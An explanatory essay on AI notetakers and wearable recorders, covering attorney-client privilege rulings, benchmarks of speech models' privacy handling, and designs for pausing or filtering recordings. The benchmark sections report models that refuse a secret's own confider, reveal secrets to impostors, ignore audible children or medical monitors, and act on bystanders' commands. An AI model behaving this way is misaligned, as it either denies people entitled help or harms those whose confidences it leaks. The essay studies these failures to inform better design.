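Most of the improvement came from flagging more sentences. By the paper's figures, Qwen found about 440 more deliberative sentences with the best prompt than with the bare question, but also raised about 630 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile if a miss is at least one and a half times as harmful as a false alarm, which is surely true for privileged material. Larooij and Graus also prioritize recall for this reason.

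Asking more models to check the answer didn't improve Qwen's results. In one setup, a second agent criticized the first agent's answer and a third settled disagreements. When the third agent agreed with the critic, it removed 611 false alarms but also 476 correct detections. A designer who adds a reviewing model to an assistant should check that it doesn't just remove warnings regardless of whether they are correct.

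BERT had the highest F1 score, but its test was easier because its training data could include sentences by the same officials. On the hardest batch, Qwen with the best prompt found 75% of the deliberative sentences and BERT found 57%. Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

A better model would still have trouble recognizing attorney-client privilege. Larooij and Graus found that, among deliberative sentences classified correctly with every version of the prompt, 85% contained first-person words and 75% contained verbs such as "could" and "should", compared with 35% and 17% of the correctly classified ordinary sentences. This wording makes opinions recognizable, but legal advice shares it with every other kind of advice, so "I think you should settle" could come from a lawyer or from the client's brother.

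Each sentence in this test also has the same label regardless of its context. That makes the task manageable for software, but it leaves out the part of the problem that Dana's three calls illustrate.

### Why live talk is harder

Lawyers reviewing a finished email can see who sent it, who received it and when, and can read the rest of the thread. They also know which lawsuit they are working on and who represented the company at the time. Gronvall and colleagues note that privileged documents typically go through several rounds of review. A later reviewer may therefore catch a first-round mistake before the other side sees the document.

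An assistant listening to a meeting has only the conversation so far, through a transcript that may contain errors.

Privileged conversations are also rarer in most people's lives than privileged documents are in a lawsuit. The keyword list wrongly flagged about 24% of the unprivileged documents. If a detector had the same error rates and one conversation in 200 was privileged, only about 2% of the conversations it flagged would be privileged.

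An assistant doesn't have to settle the legal question, because lawyers can work out later what is privileged. It could look for conversations in which a lawyer seems to be advising someone and treat all of them as confidential. It would then flag Dana's calls on all three days. Two of those flags would be legally wrong, but the company would be unlikely to want any of the calls in a widely shared summary.

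However, the assistant should not label the transcripts "privileged". The label does not create privilege, and a client who sees it may be less careful about forwarding the file.

### Heppner and Warner

The assistant can also affect the privilege itself, because its maker may count as an outsider. Two federal judges ruled on related disputes on February 10, 2026, and reached opposite results, though neither case involved a notetaker.

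Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He then used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to prepare reports on his possible defense. His lawyers had not asked him to, but he later gave them the reports. After a grand jury indicted him, federal agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Prosecutors asked for permission to read them. Judge Rakoff granted it and explained his reasons in writing a week later.

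Rakoff found that the exchanges failed at least two parts of the privilege test. Claude is not a lawyer, and he thought that alone decided the matter. The exchanges were also not confidential, partly because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected what they typed, used it for training, and could disclose it to others, including regulators. He considered the purpose of the exchanges a closer call. But since Heppner had acted on his own, the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude, and Claude disclaims giving any. Heppner could not make the documents privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterwards.

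Rakoff also rejected work-product protection. In his view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's documents were not prepared at his lawyers' request and did not reflect their strategy.

In the Michigan case, Sohyon Warner was representing herself in a lawsuit against Gilbarco and its parent company. The defendants demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti denied the request because it came too late. He also held that, even if it had been timely, the material was not discoverable and work-product protection would cover it anyway. The defendants argued that Warner had waived the protection by using ChatGPT. Patti disagreed because waiver requires disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, and AI programs are "tools, not persons", even though a company's staff may be running them in the background.

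Some accounts name the wrong judge. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Discusses A.I. Note Takers in Corporate Meetings*, which reprints a law firm's June 2026 memo, attributes the ruling to District Judge Gershwin Drain, but Drain referred the motions to Patti, who decided them and signed the order.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Patti did not decide whether using ChatGPT waives attorney-client privilege, as McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) also points out, and he cited authority that telling a third party does waive it. The rulings disagree over work product made without a lawyer's involvement. The federal rule that Patti applied in Warner's civil case covers material prepared "by another party or its representative", and Warner was representing herself. In March, a Colorado magistrate judge sided with Patti's approach in *Morgan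 v. V2X*, where the plaintiff also had no lawyer. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, she distinguished the case from Heppner's by reasoning that such a person is both party and advocate.

Meeting with a lawyer while a notetaker is running differs from both cases. The worker's two o'clock conversation was with a real lawyer and was about legal advice, so most of Rakoff's reasoning does not apply to it. The risk for her comes from a footnote. Heppner's lawyers had mentioned that some of what he typed came from them, and Rakoff replied that Heppner had waived any privilege in that information by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, just as if he had told anyone else. Her employer could argue that privilege is also waived when a wristband sends her lawyer's words to its manufacturer.

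She would have two decent replies. Rakoff relied on one company's privacy policy, and her device's terms may be stricter. And even if she has lost attorney-client privilege, the lawyer's view of her case may still be protected as work product. Under Patti's reasoning, that protection survives unless the recording is likely to reach her employer. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, courts had not directly decided as of June 2026 whether a notetaker's presence waives privilege.

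However, Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, the tool might arguably have worked like a professional acting as the lawyer's agent. He cited *Kovel*, a 1961 case about an accountant who worked for a law firm. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* describes this arrangement as possibly the best way to protect AI work, provided that the lawyer directs every step. It suits a transcription tool that the lawyer chooses and switches on, but is a poor fit for a wearable that was already recording when its owner walked in.

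### In re Otter.ai

The Otter.ai litigation is about wiretapping, but it bears on whether a notetaker's vendor is an outsider. The plaintiffs allege that Otter recorded meetings without every participant's consent and used the recordings to improve its products and train its models. Otter replied that it merely provides a service for the account holder or the meeting's host.

In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai proceed under federal wiretap law, California's privacy act and Illinois's biometric data law, as MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower ones but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the eavesdropping claims survived because the complaint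 plausibly alleged that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes. The plaintiffs could therefore argue that Otter was a third party rather than an extension of the host.

At this stage, a judge asks only whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true. Lee therefore did not find that Otter had eavesdropped on anyone. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling by reporting that the court held Otter was a third-party eavesdropper. Dinzeo's *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (2026) more cautiously describes the ruling as making that conclusion possible.

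Other courts may not require proof that a vendor used the recordings. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that courts disagree about whether a vendor becomes a third party under California law only if it uses the data, or whether being able to use it is enough.

Several of the Otter plaintiffs did not adequately plead a reasonable expectation of privacy in their meetings, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). Clifford Chance says that plaintiffs had to give details of a conversation's substance, and that calling it "private" or "sensitive" was not enough. People who sue over a confidential conversation may therefore have to reveal part of it.

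Lee did not rule on privilege, but a lawyer might infer that a vendor which counts as an outsider under wiretap law would also count as one for privilege, especially since Rakoff, too, relied on a company's own use of the data. However, if everyone in a meeting agrees to a notetaker, their consent largely removes the wiretap problem but may worsen the privilege problem, because the client has knowingly let the vendor in. A client who never knew about the recording can at least argue that she disclosed nothing voluntarily. Clients could easily be unaware of a recording. Baird Holm describes a July 2026 complaint against Granola, whose notetaker captures sound from the user's computer and never appears as a participant.

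### What lawyers must do about recording

In December 2025, the New York City Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 2025-6 on AI tools that record and summarize conversations with clients. Under the opinion, which is advisory, lawyers must get the client's consent before an AI tool records a call, even though New York otherwise lets one participant record secretly. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Is Your AI Meeting Assistant an Ethics Violation Waiting to Happen* (2026) explains that the committee considers secret recording by a lawyer deceptive because people choose their words differently when they know that a verbatim record will exist. Deleting the audio after transcription does not remove the duty to get consent, according to Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6*.

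Lawyers must also check any transcript or summary for accuracy. They should know where the vendor stores recordings, whether it trains on them and whether the user can delete them. They also need to know how to turn off recording features that start automatically.

The lawyer has less control when the client brings the device. In *Attorney Professionalism Forum*, Syracuse, Goldrich and colleagues (2026) note that the consent rule doesn't bind clients. The committee suggests asking the client not to record and warning about the risks to confidentiality and privilege. It also suggests a clause in the engagement letter under which the client's AI-made record is not conclusive against the lawyer unless the lawyer promptly gets a chance to review it. Olson (2026) reports that the American Bar Association went further in Formal Opinion 523, which lets lawyers use the engagement agreement to restrict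 clients' recording and use of AI, within ethical limits.

The worker may have signed such an agreement. Her wristband would not know about it unless she had told it.

### Keep notetakers out, or bind the vendor

Many lawyers would keep AI notetakers out of privileged meetings. Those quoted in ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* warn that sharing the notes could void the privilege, and that software writes down jokes, mistakes and offhand comments that a human would leave out. One lawyer writing in the National Law Review asks for notetakers to be disabled because of privilege concerns. The tool may also keep recording after someone leaves and send that person the rest, as a lawsuit described by Clifford Chance alleges.

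2Civility, a professionalism site for Illinois lawyers, argues that lawyers who know they are being recorded may be less willing to think aloud or admit that a case is weak, and that clients may leave out the embarrassing detail that matters most. This argument would hold even if courts decided that notetakers never waive privilege.

Other lawyers think the right contract can solve most of the problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* recommends settling in advance the vendor's rights to access and use recordings, because a vendor that keeps those rights increases the customer's exposure to lawsuits and discovery. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) adds that Rakoff applied traditional principles and that his ruling does not make every use of AI a waiver.

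The case for contracts is fairly strong. Rakoff objected to a company that could train on and disclose what it received, and Lee let the Otter case continue because of the vendor's alleged commercial use. A vendor that may do neither looks much more like an ordinary document-storage company. But no court in these cases tested such a contract, and Rakoff also gave weight to the fact that Heppner had communicated with a third party at all. A contract also doesn't cover a notetaker that another participant brings, and somebody must still sort the full transcript into privileged and unprivileged parts.

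The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Clifford Chance, which favors allowing notetakers under proper controls, still suggests restricting them in particularly sensitive discussions and considering lawyer-prepared notes when the subject is legal advice. A company could reasonably use a well-chosen notetaker for its budget meetings but not when Priya explains the bonus agreements.

The contractual route is mostly open to organizations that can negotiate. The worker accepted her wristband's standard terms when she set it up and can't change them before she meets the lawyer, so she would be safer leaving it at home.

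## Why speech models hear a privacy cue and still ignore it

If the worker takes her wristband to the lawyer's office anyway, its software must recognize that the meeting is confidential and then act on that. A model can recognize a confidential setting without acting on it. CONCORD's comparison model, which worked from text, recognized almost every relationship but still shared much of what it should have withheld. Speech language models, which process audio directly and can respond to voices and background sounds as well as words, have a similar problem.

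If a model can respond correctly only after it has detected a cue, then

P(right response) = P(cue detected) × P(right response | cue detected)

where the bar means "given that". Suppose an assistant detects 90% of legal meetings and stops recording in 20% of the ones it detects. It then handles 18% of legal meetings correctly. Perfect detection would raise that to only 20%, but stopping in 80% of the detected meetings would raise it to 72%. A manufacturer who saw only the 18% might waste its money on better microphones.

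The formula does not count lucky successes. A model that warned about privacy in every conversation would be right whenever a stranger was listening, without detecting anyone.

### VoxSafeBench

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used *VoxSafeBench* to measure both whether models hear a privacy cue and whether they act on it. In one of the benchmark's 22 tasks, someone asks for advice on a sensitive subject, such as a pregnancy, a layoff or a family conflict, while other people talk in the background. Nothing in the wording of the request indicates that anyone else is there. The model should warn the speaker, pause, or put off the answer until they can talk privately.

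The task has 400 items in English and Chinese, each combining a synthetic voice with a recorded background. A text model and then a human reviewer first confirmed that an adult making the same request in a quiet room could expect a straight answer. Every item came with a general reminder to consider who is speaking, how they speak and what is happening in the background. The reminder lists "other speakers" as an example, so an assistant without the reminder would face a harder test.

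DeepSeek-V3, a text model, labeled each response as a direct answer, a warning followed by an answer, a refusal, or unusable. To count as a warning, a response had to make clear that the setting was not private; remarking on the noise was not enough.

Separately, the researchers played the models the same audio and asked only whether another person was speaking in the background. Human listeners got this right 97.5% of the time.

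| Model | Detects background speech when asked | Warns, pauses or defers | Answers as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 91.5% | 94.3% | 5.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.5% | 72.8% | 27.3% |
| Mimo-Audio, with reasoning | 49.0% | 53.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni, with reasoning | 77.0% | 50.3% | 49.0% |
| Mimo-Audio | 37.0% | 20.3% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 61.0% | 14.3% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.5% | 8.3% | 91.5% |
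| Kimi-Audio | 35.0% | 4.5% | 14.3% |

GPT-4o-Audio mostly failed to act on the background speech it detected. It detected speech in 57.5% of cases and responded appropriately in 8.3%, so it acted on at most 14% of the voices it detected. Qwen3-Omni acted on at most 23% without reasoning and at most 65% with it. Reasoning also improved its detection, but better detection alone would have raised its rate of appropriate responses across all cases from 14% to only 18%.

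Kimi-Audio rarely answered as usual, but only because most of its responses were broken or off topic.

Gemini-3-Pro and the reasoning version of Mimo-Audio responded appropriately more often than they detected the voices, which the formula does not allow. Either the direct question misses some of what these models detect, or they sometimes warn about privacy just because the subject is sensitive. Running the same requests without background voices would help show which explanation is right, but Wang and colleagues report no such test for this task, so Gemini-3-Pro's 94.3% is a recall figure without a false alarm rate.

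Gemini-3-Pro also usually warned the speaker and then answered anyway (62% of the English items). The benchmark counts this as appropriate because a background voice may belong to someone who is welcome to listen. But everyone nearby will hear an answer played through a loudspeaker.

### Locating the failure

To find out why models failed, Wang and colleagues gave two of them the same requests with the cue written out. Gemini-3-Pro then responded appropriately every time. Qwen3-Omni with reasoning improved from 50.3% to 72.0%, so more than half of its shortfall remained. On this task, it often lacked the right rule, and it also had trouble applying the rule to sound.

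The researchers conclude that the strongest models usually detect a cue and know the right response, but fail to connect the two. Their clearest evidence comes from a related task, in which an adult asks for something unsuitable for children, such as a description of the goriest scenes in horror films, while a child is audible nearby. Qwen3-Omni detected the child 91.5% of the time when asked directly, but took the child into account in only 0.5% of its responses. Gemini-3-Pro detected the child 84.5% of the time and adapted its response 42.5% of the time, or 75% when the text mentioned the child.

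Synthetic speech does not seem to be the cause. Three adults recorded the same scripts, and the researchers reran seven of the models on their voices, leaving out GPT-4o-Audio, which OpenAI had deprecated by then. The average rate of appropriate responses on the bystander task was 41.3% with human voices and 44.2% with synthetic ones. The judge model is a slightly bigger concern, because human raters largely agreed with it on five of the safety tasks but did not check it on the bystander task.

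Asking a model directly is also an imperfect way to measure detection, because a model can encode a feature and still answer incorrectly. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) describes weaker models that could barely tell which of two clips was higher on a feature linked to pain, such as loudness, although researchers could recover those features from the models' final layers. Gemini models and Qwen3-Omni scored 72 to 100% on most of these comparisons but still could not predict whether the speaker was in pain.

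### VoxPrivacy

*VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by largely the same team, tested whether a model can keep a secret from one person and tell it to another. It used about 7,100 test items in English and Chinese, most of them with synthetic voices. One person confides something to a shared assistant, and later either the same person or somebody else asks about it. The model has to recognize from the voice who is asking.

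In the easiest task, the speaker says not to tell anyone, so the model should refuse whoever asks. In a harder one, the speaker says something like "Let's keep this between us", and the model should answer the speaker but no one else. In the hardest, the speaker gives no instruction, and the model must work out that worries about medical results, for example, are private. A model that guessed would score 50% on the two harder tasks. These are the English results:

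| Model | Tell nobody | Tell only the speaker, as instructed | Tell only the speaker, without being told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, reading text with speaker tags | 97% | 88% | 85% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 81% | 76% | 66% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 80% | 66% | 55% |
| Kimi-Audio | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Kimi-Audio, fine-tuned on this problem | 88% | 84% | 78% |

On the hardest task, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the secret to the wrong person about 31% of the time. By the paper's figures, it also refused about 37% of the time to tell the secret to the person who had confided it, so making the model more cautious would not be enough.

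Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the main barrier is connecting a voice to a privacy rule. When Gemini-2.0-Flash read the dialogues as text with every speaker tagged, it scored 85% on the hardest task, 30 points more than when it had to identify the speaker by ear. Removing the explicit instruction lowered its text score by only 3 points. Wang and colleagues write that the main barrier is common sense rather than voice processing, though elsewhere they call connecting voices to privacy rules a key challenge.

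VoxPrivacy also includes a control in which one person states a harmless fact and another asks about it. Gemini-2.5-Pro got 99% of these right and Kimi-Audio 92%, so both could follow the conversation. But a model that couldn't tell the two voices apart would do just as well, because the right response is to answer whoever asks. VoxPrivacy is therefore less able than VoxSafeBench to show whether a model missed a privacy cue or heard it and ignored it.

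When the two people had similar voices, accuracy fell by 5 points for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 6 for the fine-tuned Kimi-Audio. This matters in families, where people often sound alike.

Eighteen volunteers recorded some of the scripts, and the models ranked much as they had on synthetic speech. VoxSafeBench later reused these recordings to test newer models. Gemini-3-Pro did best, with 77% in English and 70% in Chinese, but it told an impostor the secret in about 36% of the English cases and half of the Chinese ones. It was only slightly better than Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had scored 71 to 75% on the English recordings in the two harder tasks.

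### Newer models

Later tests show some progress. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses staged conversations in which someone tells the assistant to keep certain facts from a particular listener, who then asks about them. In the paper's example, a parent orders a birthday present for a daughter, who later asks what is in the package. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 85% of these cases in English and 53% in Mandarin. GPT Realtime 2.1, at its highest reasoning setting, passed 82% in English and 72% in Mandarin.

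To pass, the assistant must keep the secret and still do whatever else the speaker asked for. The test covers only the second step of the formula, because someone has already told the assistant what to keep confidential and from whom.

Xiong and colleagues then replaced the audio with a transcript that named each speaker. Google's two Gemini models gained at most 10 points on the two kinds of case tested this way, and still failed 10 to 22% of them. A much smaller open model, Gemma 4-12B, rose from 39% to 85% on keeping secrets. The small model's errors had come mainly from confusing who said what, while the Gemini models' remaining errors were mostly about what to do.

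*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) found a similar pattern across a much wider range of cues. Its test, VoxParity, gave 28 current voice systems short customer calls in which the words stay the same but a change in the sound changes the correct action. In one call, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. All four leading systems identified the monitor when asked, but three still scheduled the disconnection, and none applied the hold that the rules for vulnerable customers require.

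Overall, the systems carried out the routine request in 41% of calls where the sound warranted protection, and overreacted in 12% of ordinary calls. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise the four leading systems' scores on calls with a cue by 4 percentage points, while perfect decisions would raise them by 28. Across all systems, the estimates were 13 and 22 points, so better hearing would still help weaker models a lot.

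### Getting a model to act on a cue

The simplest remedy is to state the rule. Some VoxParity calls came with a policy for responding to the sound, and in others the system had to infer what to do. When Mangla added the missing rule, in the form "normally do X, but if the caller sounds like Y, do Z", correct actions rose by 17 points in both models tested. This result probably overstates the benefit slightly, because a language model wrote the rules from notes that described the intended response.

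Putting the cue into words also helps. *Hear2Act* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni could identify a speaker's state from the voice with up to 85% accuracy, but chose the right next action in only 15.4% of cases when given both the audio and a transcript. Its success rate rose to 42.5% when it first wrote down the state it had inferred and then decided from the text. In VoxParity, Gemini 3.7 Flash acted correctly on 97% of the calls with a second voice when a one-word label for the cue was added. That is encouraging for bystanders, although the label came from the test's designer rather than from a detector that could be wrong.

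An ambient assistant could combine the two by having a separate detector write "medical consultation, possible relative present" into the model's instructions, next to a rule for that situation. The assistant's performance would still be limited by the detector's accuracy.

Simply telling a model to ignore bystanders is less effective. In *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs*, Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2025) told models to listen only to the main speaker, then asked about both people in the recording. Some recordings were scripted scenes performed by volunteers, including one in a waiting room. Gemini 2.5 Pro withheld the bystander's information 59% of the time. Kimi-Audio understood bystanders slightly better but withheld their information only 31% of the time. Llama-Omni2 withheld it 87% of the time, but that figure overstates how well it did, because it also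 got two thirds of the questions about the main speaker wrong.

Fine-tuning produced far larger gains. After Zhan and colleagues trained two open models on examples of when to refuse, both withheld at least 94% of the bystander's information and still answered at least 93% of the questions about the main speaker. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?*, Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026) trained Qwen3-Omni to stay silent when a bystander, rather than the wearer of the device, gave a command. Without this training, none of six models stayed silent more than 14% of the time. After it, Qwen3-Omni stayed silent for 91% of the bystanders' commands and still chose the right action for every nearby command from the wearer.

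These gains suggest that current models fail partly because nobody trained them for this. But both teams built much of their test material the same way as their training material, and Zhang and colleagues caution that their train-test split does not test new voices or new kinds of command. A fine-tuned model might therefore do much worse in a real waiting room.

### What carries over to clinics and law offices

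The gap between detecting a privacy cue and acting on it probably also exists in confidential settings, since it appears with bystanders, children and medical monitors. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that its wristband recognizes 95% of medical consultations even if the wristband records nearly all of them.

The success rates don't carry over, because none of these tests measures whether a model recognizes what kind of meeting it is in. VoxSafeBench and VoxPrivacy concern who is listening or asking, and in a consultation the same cue can mean the opposite. A second voice makes the conversation less private in VoxSafeBench's bystander task. But at the worker's ten o'clock appointment, the second voice is her doctor's, and the doctor's presence makes the conversation confidential, so an assistant that followed the bystander rule would warn her about her own doctor.

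The bystander results apply better when the assistant already knows the setting and has to notice an exception, such as a relative walking in during a visit, a housemate talking behind a patient on a telehealth call, or an outsider speaking up in a lawyer's meeting.

The task in VoxPrivacy is close to a situation the worker might face in the evening. If her husband asks the wristband's app what the lawyer said, the app has to recognize that he is not the person who was at the meeting, and that she would probably want to tell him herself. This is the hardest version of the task because she never gave the app an instruction.

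All of these tests also give the model a request to respond to, which makes it clear when to decide. A wearable that records all day has no such moment and would have to speak up uninvited to warn anyone. Models are still poor at judging when to speak, and in a consultation a mistimed response would interrupt the doctor. When Xiong and colleagues cut conversations off before anyone had addressed the assistant, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded anyway 22% of the time, and GPT Realtime 2.1 responded 28% of the time even at its highest reasoning setting.

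A wristband could meet VoxSafeBench's standard by giving a well-timed warning that other people might be listening, even if it kept recording and sent a lawyer's advice to the manufacturer.

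## Ways to stop or limit a recording

The wristband has to record less to keep the lawyer's advice from the manufacturer. With a button, the worker alone decides when it records. Rules about places and topics rely partly on software to decide, while automatic pauses and erasable buffers rely on it heavily. A device can also discard speech everywhere, so it doesn't need to know where the worker is.

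### The button and the silence timer

Bee, Amazon's wearable recorder, has one button that starts and stops recording and a green light that shows when it is recording. A button needs no detector, so it works as well on a telehealth call from the kitchen as in a clinic. It fails when the wearer forgets to press it, and the worker would have to remember twice, at ten o'clock, while her back hurts, and at two.

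As a backup, Bee stops recording automatically after a period of silence. Its product page lists settings from 5 minutes to 24 hours, and BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* describes a stop after 15 minutes. This helps when someone leaves a recorder running on a desk, but the timer would almost never go off during a consultation because people talk throughout. BGR also questions whether Bee stops at all while other people keep talking nearby.

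Muting the microphone doesn't stop an assistant from reading other sources. Amazon says the Bee wristband also learns from emails if the user shares them, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Bee's co-founder wanted a "cloud mirror" of the user's phone. A worker could mute her wristband throughout a meeting with a lawyer and still share the lawyer's follow-up email with it.

The button also gives no control to anyone else in the room. In *Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (Bishop, 2026), Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud division, objects that the new devices' consent prompt and light reach the wearer, not the people being recorded. Amazon pointed to safeguards that include automatic shutoff and reminders to ask permission, but both still depend on the wearer or the timer.

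Some smart glasses require the wearer to start each voice request. Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) describes requests that begin with "Hey Meta", though a few commands, such as "pause music", work without it in some situations. The microphone still has to listen for these phrases, and the glasses can mistake other speech for one. But the glasses will usually record nothing if the wearer forgets about them during a consultation, unlike a running Bee, which will record all of it.

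### Places and topics the user lists

With a place rule, the user draws a circular geofence on a map, and the device pauses inside it. With a topic rule, the user names subjects that the device should not keep.

By April 2025, Bee's makers had promised "Geo and Topic Fencing" on their product page. It would let users name topics that Bee should never process and places where it would automatically pause. The page still listed this as a future plan on October 3, 2026. Amazon says that since buying the company it has shipped features that draft emails, find patterns in the wearer's days and take voice notes. None of these features stops recording by place or topic, and Bee's home page does not mention any that do.

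Amazon launched its newest model, the Bee Frontier, on October 15 and put it on sale immediately, according to *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option* (Rao, 2026). Amazon has apparently not shipped fencing, about a year and a half after Bee promised it. It may have added fencing without updating these pages, but that seems unlikely, since the feature would have been an obvious reply to Williams.

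Rules that limit recording by location are not hard to build. Bee Maps, which is unrelated to Amazon's Bee, already offers them on its mapping dashcam. Bee Maps' *Data Protection & Privacy* says the camera stops recording inside a zone the driver has drawn, but its *Privacy Zones* says the camera stops uploading. The difference matters for a confidential conversation, because a recording that stays on the device could still be uploaded later or demanded in a lawsuit.

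The dashcam company also discards the first and last 500 meters of every trip. Drivers can extend this to 1,000 meters but can't turn it off. This protects most drivers' homes without requiring them to draw or remember anything.

A place rule misses every place that is not on the list, including a lawyer's office the worker is visiting for the first time. It can also miss listed places, because a phone's position is imprecise indoors. The worker could widen the zone around a listed place to allow for this, but it would then include the sandwich shop downstairs. When the phone's position is uncertain, the device should pause if any part of the area where it might be overlaps a zone. This would cause more unnecessary pauses in a city, but the worker can correct them with the button.

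Software has to process some of the words to recognize a topic, so a topic rule can only stop it from keeping words it has already processed. The list of blocked topics is also sensitive, because the worker has to mention painkillers or her lawsuit to the company to keep them out of its recordings.

### Automatic pauses

With an automatic pause, a classifier estimates from sound, location or words how likely a setting is to be confidential, and the device stops recording when the estimate passes a threshold. This method doesn't require a list of confidential settings, but if the classifier misses one, the device keeps recording without alerting the wearer.

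A British project tried a simple version in three care homes, where it used microphones for 12 months to assess how residents with dementia walked. Residents and carers were reluctant to consent because the system could capture their conversations at any time, so the project switched off audio capture whenever software detected speech. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities*, which describes the project, reports that a background radio could trigger the detector so often that the system missed large parts of a resident's day.

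The same paper tested this kind of muting on artificial mixtures of speech and household sounds. When the speech was 5 decibels quieter than the background, the detector missed some of it, and the speech recognizer Whisper still recovered 22% of the words. With no speech added, Whisper matched about 3% by chance.

The paper also shows why manufacturers should not test muting with the same detector that controls it. In recordings from people's homes, the detector that controlled the muting found speech in only 0.05% of the remaining audio. A different detector found speech in 13.4%, down from 20% before muting. The recordings were unlabeled, so the true figure is unknown, but the first detector would naturally miss the same speech it had missed during muting.

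Detecting speech is much easier than detecting a consultation, but a wristband that paused for all speech would protect the worker's privacy at the expense of every recording she wanted.

### Filters for screens

Assistants that watch a screen usually filter parts of what they see. Microsoft's Recall takes a screenshot of the desktop every few seconds and makes the screenshots searchable with models that run on the computer. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) reports that early versions did not filter sensitive content. After criticism from the public and security researchers, Microsoft added a filter for recognized patterns of credentials, such as passwords.

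A filter can leave many credentials out of a recording because they have a recognizable form. A lawyer's opinion of a case usually has no such form, so the same filter would probably record a lawyer's email saying that a worker waited too long to report her injury.

Meeting software can be even less selective. According to Negi and Beshane, Zoom's AI Companion has controls for an account or a whole session, but none for particular kinds of content during a meeting. A company could turn it off for the whole meeting in which Priya explains the bonus agreements, but could not set it to ignore only her explanation.

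PerceptFence is a design for finer control over an assistant that watches a shared screen. It decides separately whether the assistant may see each piece of content, remember it, and repeat it. If a screen shows a support ticket and a password, for example, PerceptFence replaces the password with a placeholder before the assistant sees the screen. It may let the assistant remember the ticket number, and it checks the reply in case it still contains the password.

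All of PerceptFence's tests use invented screens and text, and the software does not yet capture a live screen. In the most realistic test, a browser displayed 480 screens from technical support work, and text-recognition software read them. The screens contained 1,560 planted secrets and personal details. The text-recognition software garbled 592 of them, and PerceptFence removed 889 of the remaining 968, or 92%. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal information, removed 58%. A model that looks directly at the picture might read some of the 592 that the test leaves out.

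PerceptFence removed fewer people's names than Presidio (49% compared with 73%) because a name in ordinary text has no fixed pattern. It also removed text the user needed, keeping only 76% of the useful text on types of screen that the researchers had not used while writing the rules. In all 45 cases where a server's address appeared, PerceptFence wrongly treated it as part of an email address and deleted it, although a support engineer might have been asking about that server.

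Almost all of the measured protection came from removing text before it reached the assistant. In a separate test with disguised secrets, PerceptFence caught about 40% with or without the memory and reply checks. The short test scenes also gave the first step labels, such as "terminal secret", that it would not have in practice. Because these labels identified the kind of situation, the results from these scenes don't measure whether PerceptFence could recognize a confidential setting.

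### A buffer that the device can erase

An assistant can also hold the latest audio in temporary memory while the detector runs, then save or erase it. Nothing, including a live transcript, should leave the device before that decision.

Suppose the detector needs 60 seconds of speech. Conversations contain pauses, so the device has to hold more than 60 seconds of audio. If people talk for a share *s* of the time and the detector takes *d* seconds to run, the buffer must hold

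T = 60 / s + d

seconds. With speech 80% of the time and a 5-second delay, T is 80 seconds. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* cites a set of everyday recordings, made with microphones near the ear, in which speech filled about 45% of the time. At that rate T rises to 138 seconds. A physical examination with long silences could take longer still.

If the buffer is shorter than T, it fills up before the detector has decided whether the conversation is confidential. The device must then either save the oldest audio, including the start of every confidential conversation, or delete it and lose the start of every ordinary one.

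| Buffer length | Leaked or lost in a brisk conversation (T = 80 s) | Leaked or lost in a slow conversation (T = 138 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 50 s | 108 s |
| 60 s | 20 s | 78 s |
| 80 s | none | 58 s |
| 140 s | none | none |

At a normal rate, people speak about 100 words in 50 seconds, enough for a patient to explain why she has come.

A longer buffer delays notes and reminders. It also keeps confidential speech on the device longer, where a thief might get it or a crash report might include it. Memory is not a reason to keep the buffer short, since uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples a second takes up 32 kilobytes a second, and 138 seconds fit into about 4.4 megabytes.

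The detector has to run throughout a conversation. If it checks only the start, and the worker and her lawyer talk about traffic for five minutes, the device will clear the conversation before any legal advice begins. The device also has to hold each second of audio in a buffer for T seconds before saving it. The buffer will then still contain the lawyer's first words of advice when the detector recognizes them, unless the earlier small talk has slowed the detector down. After the meeting, the detector needs another minute or two of ordinary speech to register the change, and a device designed to be cautious would erase that speech too.

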